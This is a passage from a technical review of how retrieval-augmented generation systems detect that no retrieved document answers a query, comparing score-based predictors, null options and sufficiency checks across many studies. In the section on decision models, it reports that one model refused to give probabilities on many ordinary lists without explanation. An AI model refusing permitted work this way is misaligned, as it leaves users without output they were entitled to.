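| Adapted NQC: standard deviation ÷ mean absolute score | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Largest standard deviation of the first 2, first 3, … or all 25 scores | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
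| Adapted SMV: standard deviation × top score | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On BRIGHT, using the top score to judge whether a search has failed is barely better than chance. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to retrievers' training, which rewards closeness in meaning, so a document can score very highly while violating the one condition that matters. All five spread-based predictors do better, and the choice among them makes little difference. The largest gain was for the embedding model Instructor-Large on BEIR, from 0.58 with the top score to 0.74 with the adapted SMV.

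The spread-based predictors also do worse on harder tasks. The score gap's AUROC falls from 0.75 on BEIR to 0.62 on BRIGHT, almost as steeply as the top score's. At 0.62, a failed search looks better than a successful one in 38% of comparisons. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. Switching from the top score to the gap raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.77 on one set of BRIGHT questions about theorems, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.56 on TEMPO's questions about quantitative finance. The gap had the higher AUROC on 23 of the 28 datasets.

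Holdcroft and colleagues then used 14 retrievers to test whether abstaining on low-confidence searches leads to better answers. For each of the 1,384 BRIGHT questions, the language model Qwen3.6-27B wrote an answer from the top five documents, and GPT-4o judged it against the documents known to be relevant. They instructed Qwen not to refuse, so that only the scores would determine when the system abstained. The table shows how many answers were right when the system answered only the questions with the highest confidence.

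| Share of questions answered | Chosen by top score | Chosen by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% right | 74.1% right |
| 25% | 65.6% right | 71.0% right |
| 50% | 64.5% right | 68.8% right |
| 100% | 63.5% right | 63.5% right |

Choosing questions by top score hardly helps. With one retriever, Qwen2, it made results much worse: only 39% of answers were right for the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 66% for all questions. Choosing 10% by the score gap instead gave 77%. But for RaDeR, one of the models trained for reasoning, the top score worked better at 10% coverage, with 73% right compared with 67% for the score gap.

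Even the gap, when used to decide which questions to answer, withholds more right answers than wrong ones. Without abstention, an average retriever leads to about 879 right and 505 wrong answers. If the system answers only the half of the questions with the largest gaps, it gives 476 right and 216 wrong answers, so it avoids 289 wrong answers but loses 403 right ones. A signal this weak suits a system in which abstaining does little harm, such as one that runs a second, more thorough search before giving up.

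Part of the weakness may come from the answering model. Qwen answered about 64% of the questions correctly overall, and it probably answered some from memory when the search had failed, which a prediction based on the search alone can't account for.

### Retrieval failures are not no-answer queries

*The Magnitude Mirage* counts a search as failed if it retrieved no relevant document even though the collection contained one. Holdcroft and colleagues report about one to five relevant documents per query in BEIR, two to four in TEMPO and four to five in BRIGHT. Their measure of success, nDCG above zero, also requires a relevant document to exist. nDCG divides a ranking's score by that of the best possible ranking, which is zero if nothing is relevant. The study therefore does not test collections without an answer.

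The figure for NFCorpus, a medical dataset, looks too low. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, who introduced BEIR in 2021, list an average of 38 relevant documents per query for it. NFCorpus is also the only one of the four BEIR datasets on which the top score did better than the gap, at 0.75 to 0.74. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to its very short queries and unusual collection, but we would also expect it if having many good answers brings the scores in the list closer together.

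The results may still partly carry over, since a retrieval failure and a no-answer query both produce a list without a relevant document. But the two groups of queries can differ. Retrieval tends to fail when the query and the relevant document share little wording or meaning, and such queries may match everything in the collection about equally badly, while a no-answer query can have a hard distractor that matches it almost perfectly.

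If the relevant document is deleted from a successful search, the predictor's ability to detect the failure depends on how the distractors score. In the steep list above, removing the document at 0.85 leaves 0.62 at the top. If the document that then enters the bottom of the list scores 0.57, the gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.05, and the predictor correctly reports a failure. But if the second document had scored 0.80, because it covers the right garage at the wrong time of day, the list after the deletion would run from 0.80 to 0.57, and the gap would still be 0.23.

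Developers can run this test on their own collections by removing the relevant documents, as Fischer and colleagues did for Munin. They should compute the AUROC across all queries, comparing searches with and without the relevant documents, because a deployed system never runs the same query in both conditions.

### Learning the pattern from labelled queries

Every predictor so far assumes which pattern of scores means a search has succeeded. In *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024) instead train a small model to learn the pattern from examples. Their method needs only the scores, so it also works with a commercial reranker whose internals are hidden.

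First, the reranker scores ten candidates for each of a set of queries with known relevant documents. A program sorts the ten scores and records how well the reranker ordered the candidates. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this quality from the sorted scores:

u = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

The fitting includes a small penalty on large weights. For a new query, the system computes u from the ten scores and abstains if u is below a threshold. The top score is a special case, with a weight of 1 on s₁ and 0 on the rest. The gap between the first two scores is another, with weights of 1 on s₁, −1 on s₂ and 0 on the rest.

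Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 22 models on six datasets in English, French and Chinese, fitting the regression on 80% of the queries and testing it on the rest. They abstained on more and more queries, starting with those where confidence was lowest, and measured how well the remaining lists were ordered. On their scale, 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 100 means abstaining on the worst lists first. The columns for SciDocs (scientific papers) and StackOverflow (programming questions) show how much the best signal depends on the number of relevant candidates.

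| Signal | Average of six datasets | SciDocs (4.9 of 10 candidates relevant) | StackOverflow (1.2 of 10 relevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 27.5 | 49.2 | 20.7 |
| Standard deviation | 28.5 | 58.7 | 24.6 |
| Gap between first and second | 21.5 | 4.7 | 35.7 |
| Regression | 37.4 | 65.4 | 42.6 |

A gap between the first and second candidates' scores suggests that the search succeeded if only one candidate is relevant, but it means almost nothing if five are, because the second should then score highly too. The regression weights on SciDocs reflected this. They were positive for the five top-ranked candidates and negative for the other five, so the regression in effect measured the gap between the two groups.

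The top score did slightly better than the regression on AskUbuntu, a set of technical questions, as did the gap between the first and second scores on the Chinese dataset mMARCO. The regression needed little labelled data. For one model that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined closely, it began to outperform the standard deviation after 9 to 80 labelled queries, depending on the dataset, and after 38 on average. But the labelled queries have to resemble the ones the system will receive, since weights fitted on one dataset often did worse on another than the plain standard deviation. Abstention also worked better with better rerankers.

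These rerankers are from 2024 or earlier. The test has the same gap as the one in *The Magnitude Mirage*, because every query had at least one relevant document among its ten candidates. The regression therefore learned to recognise badly ordered lists, not lists with nothing relevant in them. A developer could add no-answer queries to the labelled set, with a quality of zero, and the regression would then learn any difference in shape between the two kinds of list. The published scores do not show how large that difference is.

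### From a good search to a right answer

The goal of RAG is a good answer, which depends on more than the search. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five QPP methods on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the answers from the top two documents. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each method's predictions followed answer quality. The correlation is 1 if the two put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

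The correlations were weak, and the top score did better than NQC with all three search methods:

| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 reranked by MonoT5 | E5 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| NQC | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Five QPP methods combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| The same five plus the model's confidence in its answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The first two rows seem to contradict *The Magnitude Mirage*. One likely reason is that the questions in Natural Questions mostly concern simple facts, for which closeness in meaning is a better guide than it is in BRIGHT. The ranker's training may be another reason. MonoT5 judges each document separately as "true" or "false", so the level of its scores is meaningful in a way that a contrastively trained retriever's is not. A list of five documents that all score near the maximum is then probably good, although NQC rates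 it low because the scores barely vary. The training explanation does not account for the E5 result, since E5 is trained contrastively. Developers should therefore compare the top score with the spread on their own system before replacing one with the other.

The last row adds a signal available only after the search, the probability the language model assigned to the words of its answer. The improvement suggests that the two signals capture different kinds of failure. To use the second signal, however, the system has to write the answer before it can decide whether to show it.

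Predicting whether the documents had improved the answer was harder still, with correlations of at most 0.20 for any single QPP method. Even a perfect prediction of relevance would not be enough, because a relevant passage can still lead the model to a wrong answer. In one example, the model was asked who won the most MVP awards in the NBA and correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any documents. It got the answer wrong after the search found a relevant passage about a player who won the award a record six times, because the passage did not name him.

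Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026), in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, found an even larger gap between how well QPP predicts ranking quality and how well it predicts answer quality. They took 56 queries, had GPT-4o write 30 new versions of each, and used QPP to choose which version to run. With an embedding retriever, NQC had a correlation of 0.33 with ranking quality but −0.04 with the share of expected facts in the answer.

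They also calculated how well the system would do if it always chose the wording of the question that gave the best ranking. With BM25, this scored 0.34 on a strict measure of essential facts in the answer. Choosing the wording that contained the rarest word scored 0.38, without using the search results. The best possible choice for the answers would have scored 0.54. Choosing between wordings of one question is a different task from deciding whether to answer it, and small differences in ranking matter less when the alternative is no relevant document. Still, the result shows that a better predictor of ranking quality would not necessarily produce better answers.

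### Agents that search several times

An agent that decides when to search could use QPP after each search to judge whether to read the results or try another query. In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined two such agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on the same 3,610 questions. They applied QPP to each agent's first query and compared the prediction with the quality of the agent's final answer.

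All the correlations were positive but small, ranging from 0.05 to 0.25 for Search-R1 and from 0.01 to 0.17 for R1-Searcher. NQC again did worst on MonoT5's scores. Predicted search quality also tended to fall from one search to the next, and in one failed example, the agent's later queries drifted off topic.

Simply counting an agent's searches predicted answer quality more closely than any QPP method did in five of the six combinations of agent and search method. The more searches an agent made, the worse its answer tended to be, with correlations of −0.28 to −0.32 for Search-R1. Hard questions probably cause both the extra searches and the wrong answers, so forcing an agent to stop early would not necessarily help. But an agent that has searched five times without settling on an answer has a reason to consider reporting that it found none.

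Both agents are built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Current agents may recover better from a bad first search, which would further weaken the link between the first query's scores and the final answer.

### How reliable the predictors are

The best predictor changes from study to study. In *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025) compared QPP methods across several collections and across keyword, embedding and hybrid search. They found that a predictor's reliability depended heavily on both the collection and the search engine, and concluded that this limits the practical use of QPP for treating some queries differently from others. According to Holdcroft and colleagues' summary of the study, treating queries differently brought only marginal gains.

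That is a serious objection to using any of these formulas without testing them. A developer who adopts the score gap because it worked on BRIGHT has little reason to expect it to work on a city's parking pages. The objection is weaker if the developer first tests several predictors on labelled queries from the collection they will search, which takes an afternoon if the labels exist.

One attempt to make the predictions more stable is to use more than one query. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *RAQG-QPP*, argue that a few words are often a poor expression of what a person wants, so the scores from a single search are a small and noisy sample. Their system looks for similar queries in a log of past searches and can have a language model write further versions based on them. It runs each version through a search engine, applies a predictor such as NQC to every list, and combines the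 results:

φ⁺(q) = (1 − λ) · φ(q) + λ · Σᵥ wᵥ · φ(v)

Here φ(q) is the prediction for the original query, φ(v) is the prediction for version v, and λ sets how much the other versions count. The weights wᵥ sum to 1 and are larger for versions whose results overlap more with the original's. The extra searches can use BM25 even if the original search used a neural ranker, which avoids applying NQC to neural scores, where it works poorly.

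On two standard sets of web queries, this improved on the best earlier method of the same type by up to 30% for rankers such as MonoT5. The approach is appealing for no-answer queries because a distractor that happens to match one wording may not match the others. But it loses the main advantage of QPP, which was that it used scores the search had already produced. Each prediction now takes several more searches and, in the full version, a language model to write the queries. A developer could use the same computing time to have a model read the retrieved pages.

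## Training a model to choose none of the candidates

Query performance prediction uses the scores of a ranker whose training data included almost no lists without a relevant candidate. A developer who can train the model can instead add "none of these qualifies" as a possible output and train the model on queries for which that output is correct. Four designs are common: an extra candidate that stands for "none", a no-answer score in systems that mark answers in a text, a separate yes-or-no decision for each candidate, and a written "none of the above" choice.

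### A null candidate

A softmax ranker can abstain if its list includes one more candidate, the null candidate, which stands for "none of these". If the null candidate scores s₀ and the n real candidates score s₁ to sₙ, then

P(none) = exp(s₀) / [ exp(s₀) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) ]

The null score can be a single learned number or the output of a small network that takes the query as input. During training, the null candidate is the right choice only for no-answer queries. A single learned number also gives the scores the fixed reference point that InfoNCE lacks. Raising the scores of all the parking pages by the same amount now changes the loss, which it didn't before, because it moves them closer to the null score or past it.

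Ordinary ranking data cannot teach a model to choose the null candidate. The slope of the loss with respect to the null candidate's score, s₀, is P(none) − 1 for a no-answer query and P(none) for any other query. If every training query has an answer, the slope is always positive, so each training step pushes s₀ lower and the model ends up never choosing "none". The reranker in *Pruning the Index Contents for Memory Efficient Open-Domain QA* (2021) is trained on the usual kind of list, with exactly one correct passage plus hard negatives from the retriever. Adding a null candidate to this reranker would also require adding training lists without a correct passage.

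P(none) also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the null candidate scores 2 and every other candidate scores 0. The exponential of 2 is 7.39 and the exponential of 0 is 1.

| Candidates, all scoring 0 | P(none) with a null score of 2 | Null score that gives 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 10) = 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 100) = 0.07 | 4.3 |

The 90 extra pages are as useless as the first ten, yet they cut the probability of "none" to a sixth. A system that abstains when P(none) is above 0.4 would abstain on the short list and answer on the long one. To restore P(none) to 0.42, developers have to raise the null score by ln 10, or about 2.3, and they have to recalibrate it whenever they change the length of the list.

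Comparing s₀ with the highest single score, instead of the whole sum, helps less than it seems to. Because real scores vary, the best of 100 useless candidates usually scores higher than the best of 10. If their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an s₀ of 2 is higher than all 10 scores 79% of the time, but higher than all 100 only 10% of the time.

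### The no-answer margin

Extractive question answering systems mark the answer as a span of words in a text. The model gives every word one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end, and a span's score is the sum of the two. A system that can abstain also computes a null score for "this text has no answer", often from a special marker at the beginning of the input. The decision then rests on the margin:

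margin = null score − highest span score

The system abstains if the margin is above a threshold, which developers tune on held-out questions, some with an answer and some without. In the parking example, the highest-scoring span might be Harbour Street's daytime price, with a start score of 3.9 and an end score of 3.1, for a total of 7.0. If the null score is 6.4, the margin is −0.6. The system would return the wrong price at a threshold of 0 but abstain at a threshold of −1.

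A constant added to both scores cancels out of the margin, so the scores need to be comparable only with each other. The model processes a long text in several overlapping windows, most of which hold no answer even when the text does. Implementations usually take the lowest null score of any window, since one window with an answer is enough to make the text answerable.

*Answering Any-hop Open-domain Questions with Iterative Document Reranking* (2020) instead uses a reader that takes the question and the top documents, predicts the probability that they contain no answer, and compares it with the probability of the best span. The system therefore decides whether to abstain after the search, when it can read the text closely.

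The training set needs questions like the unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0, where the passage contains a plausible wrong answer but no right one. Without them, the model could learn to give a high null score only when the passage and the question are about different subjects.

### A separate yes or no for each candidate

A system can also judge each candidate separately and return nothing if none passes. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) computes each passage's probability of relevance independently and takes its irrelevant training passages from the top 1,000 results of a keyword search. This design needs no null candidate, and no-answer queries fit its training data unchanged, as lists in which every passage is labeled irrelevant.

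Each added candidate is another chance for a false alarm, even though it does not change the other candidates' scores. If each distractor has a 1% chance of being wrongly accepted and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for a list of 10 distractors and 63% for a list of 100.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a model judges each option separately. They tested Jev, which belongs to a new class of decision models that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The task was mostly to pick the right label for a customer's request. When Jev answered a separate yes/no question about each option, adding options had almost no effect on the scores. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage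 points less accurate than having Jev choose from the full list. With 128 options, the separate questions led to the right label 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the list. Presenting the alternatives together evidently helps a model choose between similar options.

The natural cut-off of 50% is also unreliable. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that Jev often gives "yes" a probability below 50% when it is the correct answer to a single yes/no question, but says "yes" too readily when asked separate questions about many possible labels. The probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave Jev the question of whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, along with the two passages containing their birth dates. When asked whether each passage supports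 the answer, Jev gave probabilities of 0.31 and 0.14. When asked whether each has information that answers part of the question, it gave 0.63 and 0.52. A system with a 50% cut-off would have reported that nothing was relevant under the first wording and returned both passages under the second.

The difficulty may arise partly because yes/no questions leave no room for uncertainty about the question itself. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on true/false questions for which the exact probability is known. Jev's answers fitted a model in which a third option, "I don't know", is assigned some of the probability but is left out of the output. Restoring that share raised the median score on Porcedda's accuracy measure from 0.771 to 0.978.

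### A written "none of the above"

The last design adds "none of the above" to the list of options the model chooses from. It needs no change to the model, and it works through a prompt even without training. A developer can also add documents that state what is missing from the collection, which then compete with the other documents. The model reads "none" together with all the other options, so it can compare them, which it cannot do when it judges each candidate separately.

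The drawback is that every option can affect the probabilities of the others. Rajput and colleagues added a single option to a choice between the right label and its strongest rival. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, the typical change was a factor of 2.8. The study did not include a "none" option, but there is little reason to expect its odds to be more stable. A threshold tuned on lists of five options therefore needs retesting before use on lists of fifty.

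### Lists with only hard distractors

All four designs need training examples in which the right decision is to reject everything:

| Design | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Null candidate | Lists with a relevant candidate, and lists of hard distractors for which the null candidate is right |
| No-answer margin | Texts with a marked answer, and texts with only a plausible wrong answer |
| Yes/no per candidate | Candidates labelled "yes" or "no", including the near misses for queries that have no answer |
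| Written "none" | Lists on which "none" is right, and lists on which "none" is wrong |

Training on random distractors helps little. The model soon learns to reject obvious mismatches, such as ten recipes for a query about parking, and those examples then contribute almost no loss.

Developers can also create harder training examples by deleting the relevant documents from a candidate list, as Fischer and colleagues did to test Munin, and can train on each list both before and after the deletion. If an unlabelled relevant passage remains, however, the example trains the model to reject a good answer, so developers need to check the remaining passages before they label the list "none".

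### Three decision models with nothing right to choose

Munot's October 2026 study shows how much the choice of distractors affects the results. Munot tested three decision models, Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Each model gives the options on a list probabilities that always add up to 1. Munot used three datasets. In MetaTool, the model selects software tools for a request. In HotpotQA, it selects passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and selects the articles that were violated.

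Munot removed every correct choice and filled each list either with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset or with the example's own distractors. The first test offered no "none" option, so the model's top choice was always wrong. The table shows the average probability the model gave that choice. Most lists had ten choices, so a model with no preference would give each about 0.10.

| Dataset and choices | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
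|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MetaTool, own distractors | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, own distractors | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ECtHR, own distractors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Random tools, which have nothing to do with the request, got almost the same confidence as similar ones, as one would expect from probabilities that only compare the options with each other. Models that are well calibrated on ordinary lists can still be overconfident when no option is correct. On ECtHR lists with exactly one correct article, the models' average calibration error was only 1 to 3 percentage points, but they were 83% to 87% confident in their choices on lists with no correct article.

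The second test added a "none of the above" option, which was the only correct choice. The table shows how often the models chose it.

| Dataset and choices | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, own distractors | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| ECtHR, own distractors | 37% | 7% | 17% |

HotpotQA gives the fairest comparison because it is the only dataset in this test with both kinds of distractor. The models' false-alarm rate on no-answer lists rose from 0%, to the nearest percent, with random passages to between 12% and 21% with the question's own distractors. For the question about Rubin and Sharapova, those distractors are pages about tournaments in which Rubin played, which are the kind of pages a real search would return. A developer who tested only with random passages would miss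 these false alarms until the system was in use.

The ECtHR results are much worse, probably not only because the distractors are hard. People bring cases to the court because they believe somebody violated their rights, so the facts nearly always suggest a violation of some article. To choose "none" correctly, a model must predict that the judges found no violation, which is difficult even for a lawyer.

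GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to give probabilities, and it refused 46% of all the lists of random choices. The tables count only the lists it answered. When Munot added a "none" option to one refused request, the model answered, so some refusals may stand in for a missing "none" option. But the model gives no reason for refusing, and it also refused about 4% of ordinary lists and yes/no questions. The study does not report how often the three models chose "none" when a correct choice was available.

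### Removing the right option from a multiple-choice question

In March 2025, Tam, Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 28 general language models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, accuracy fell by 30% to 50% in both large and small models. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models at the time, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead.

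Performance fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the result first and then check whether it is listed. In subjects such as business ethics, a model has to judge how good each option is, and it can accept the best of several bad ones. The wording of the option also affected performance. A small Llama model chose correctly 32% of the time when the option read "None of the above", but only 13% of the time when it read "Answer not found".

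Newer models do better on mathematics but still make this mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and let nine models choose an option or abstain. The instructions offered 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the models to abstain if no option was correct. To separate not knowing the answer from failing to reject the options, Kim and Jung looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three ordinary runs. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19% and GPT-4.1-nano on 46%.

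Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 made hardly any difference, but the instructions mattered far more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9% of the questions when told that there might be no correct one, 31% when given only the scoring rule, and 33% when told to abstain if unsure. A much larger penalty might have had more effect, because these were mild. Under the scoring rule, guessing improves the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20%, and a penalty of −2 raises that threshold only to 33%. Telling a model to abstain when unsure doesn't help if the model is confident in its wrong choice.

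Deleting the labelled answer can leave another correct answer among the options. For example, the options for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots include both 1:04 and 15:60. Kim and Jung excluded 119 of the original 1,237 questions because they had such alternatives or wrong labels. Without this step, GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices would have been 20% instead of 14%.

Video questions are harder. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from questions about videos and added "none of the above". On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that option 34% of the time, and the ten open models chose it 8% to 41% of the time. Without a "none" option or any instruction about it, the models almost never pointed out that the answer was missing. Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date, but two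 of the patterns matter for designing training data.

The open models did worse on questions about the order of events, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the removed answer. This agrees with Munot's HotpotQA result. Showing the models more frames of the video raised their accuracy on ordinary questions but made them less likely to notice a missing answer. Asking the models to check each option step by step helped considerably. Qwen3-VL's detection rate rose from 17% to 48%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67% to 64% and its replies grew from about 8 tokens (short pieces of text) to more than 1,000.

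### Choosing "none" when the answer is on the list

The tests by Kim and Jung and by Wang and colleagues offered the option to abstain only after removing the right answer, so they cannot show whether a model chooses "none" too readily. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding "none" to lists that contained the right answer lowered the accuracy of the image model InternVL2.5-8B on bird photographs from 61.4% to 55.7%.

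Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested both situations with recent models. They wrote 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic and gave each model four possible answers plus "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with another wrong answer.

| Model | Abstains, answer on the list | Abstains, answer removed | Difference in points |
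|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

ChatGPT Astra abstained nearly as often when the answer was present as when it had been removed, so its results for removed answers alone overstate how well it noticed the removals. Only the differences for Astra and Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

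However, the test is harsher than it looks because the models had no documents to consult and the questions concern particular findings in specialist papers. A model that does not know the answer cannot tell when it is missing, so abstaining is reasonable in both versions. The results therefore reflect each model's willingness to guess more than its ability to reject a list of passages it can read. Also, no expert checked the questions.

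In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models long passages and multiple-choice questions about them, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For some questions, they removed the right answer from the options. When the instructions allowed the reply "none" but didn't list it as an option, Qwen3-8B chose a wrong answer for 98% of the questions that had no right one. This fell to 46% when "none of these" was listed as an option. Listing it made little difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model (12% against 10%).

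Eltahir and colleagues also tried a format that merges the options for five questions into one long list and allows "none" only in the instructions. All eleven models had fewer false alarms with separate questions that printed "none" as an option than with the merged list, but ten of them also rejected more questions that had an answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash's false alarm rate fell from 28% to 12%, while its rate of wrongly choosing "none" rose from 14% to 27%.

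Easy distractors can hide this error. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, asked eight models to identify crop diseases, pests and plants in photographs. The wrong options came either from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, or from other datasets, where many were obviously implausible. In 30% of the questions, the correct choice was "none of the above" because the right answer was missing. Gemma-4-31B chose "none" for 62% of these questions when the options were implausible, compared with 46% when they were plausible. But implausible options also led seven of the eight models to choose "none" more often when the right answer was listed, so they made the models more likely to reject a list without making them better at recognizing when the right answer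 was missing.

Ranario and colleagues also offered "I don't know" as a separate option. When they removed it, Gemma-4-31B chose "none" more often, by 4.9 points when "none" was right and by 5.6 points when it was wrong. Developers who want "none" to mean that the list holds no answer should therefore give the model another way to express doubt.

Training can shift the balance between the two errors. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on three versions of each question: the original, one with "none" in place of the right answer, and one with "none" in place of a wrong answer. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer a correct reply to an incorrect one.

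| Test questions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "none" option | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None" is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

With DPO, the model got twice as many questions right when the correct answer was missing from the options, but its accuracy fell by more than nine points when the correct answer was there. Its score on questions without a "none" option hardly changed, so it had not forgotten the subject matter and was probably choosing "none" too often. If every mistake counts the same, DPO improves overall accuracy only when more than 24% of the questions have no correct option. If 5% of them have none, DPO would lower overall accuracy from 62% to 55%.

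## Checking whether the retrieved evidence is enough

Query performance prediction uses only scores, and a null option is ranked with the candidates on a list. A RAG system can also check after retrieval, by having a language model read the passages and judge whether they contain the answer. This can catch problems that don't show up in the scores, such as the Harbour Street page giving a price only for the daytime. Language models judge this fairly well when it is their only task, but much worse when they also have to produce an answer. Some improvements to the search reduce their accuracy further.

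### Relevance and sufficiency

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient evidence with an example. A user asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web error "404, Page Not Found" its number. One passage places the room at CERN. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake. Both passages are highly relevant, and a reranker could reasonably score them alike, but only the CERN passage answers the question.

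*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the study behind that article, defines passages C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a missing link. For example, passages that say only that Bob's mother comes from New York are not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. They become sufficient if they also say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

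The definition does not mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions that nobody has checked. However, a passage stating a wrong answer also counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, marking whether the passages were enough to answer the question, and tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. The prompt told the model to break the question into steps and answer each one before deciding. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without it. A simpler method, which checks whether the known right answer appears in the passages, agreed on 81%, but a live system can't use it because it doesn't have the right answer. With only 115 pairs, the true rate for Gemini with the worked example could be anywhere between about 87%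 and 96%.

### What models do when the passages fall short

Five models from 2024 had to answer the questions in the same 115 pairs. The passages were sufficient in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Wrong, passages sufficient | Wrong, passages insufficient | Abstains, passages insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
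| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised sufficient passages 93% of the time when that was its only task. When asked to answer questions, it abstained on only half of those with insufficient passages.

Adding passages can also make a model answer where it would otherwise have abstained. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the higher figure covers only questions for which the search found too little, and those may be harder than average. Joren and colleagues also found that on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them. Much of that drop is desirable, because 77% of the questions came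 with sufficient passages.

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many right answers. On the larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the passages contained half of the answer and the model filled in the rest from its training.

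Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer will be wrong:

risk = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · sufficient)

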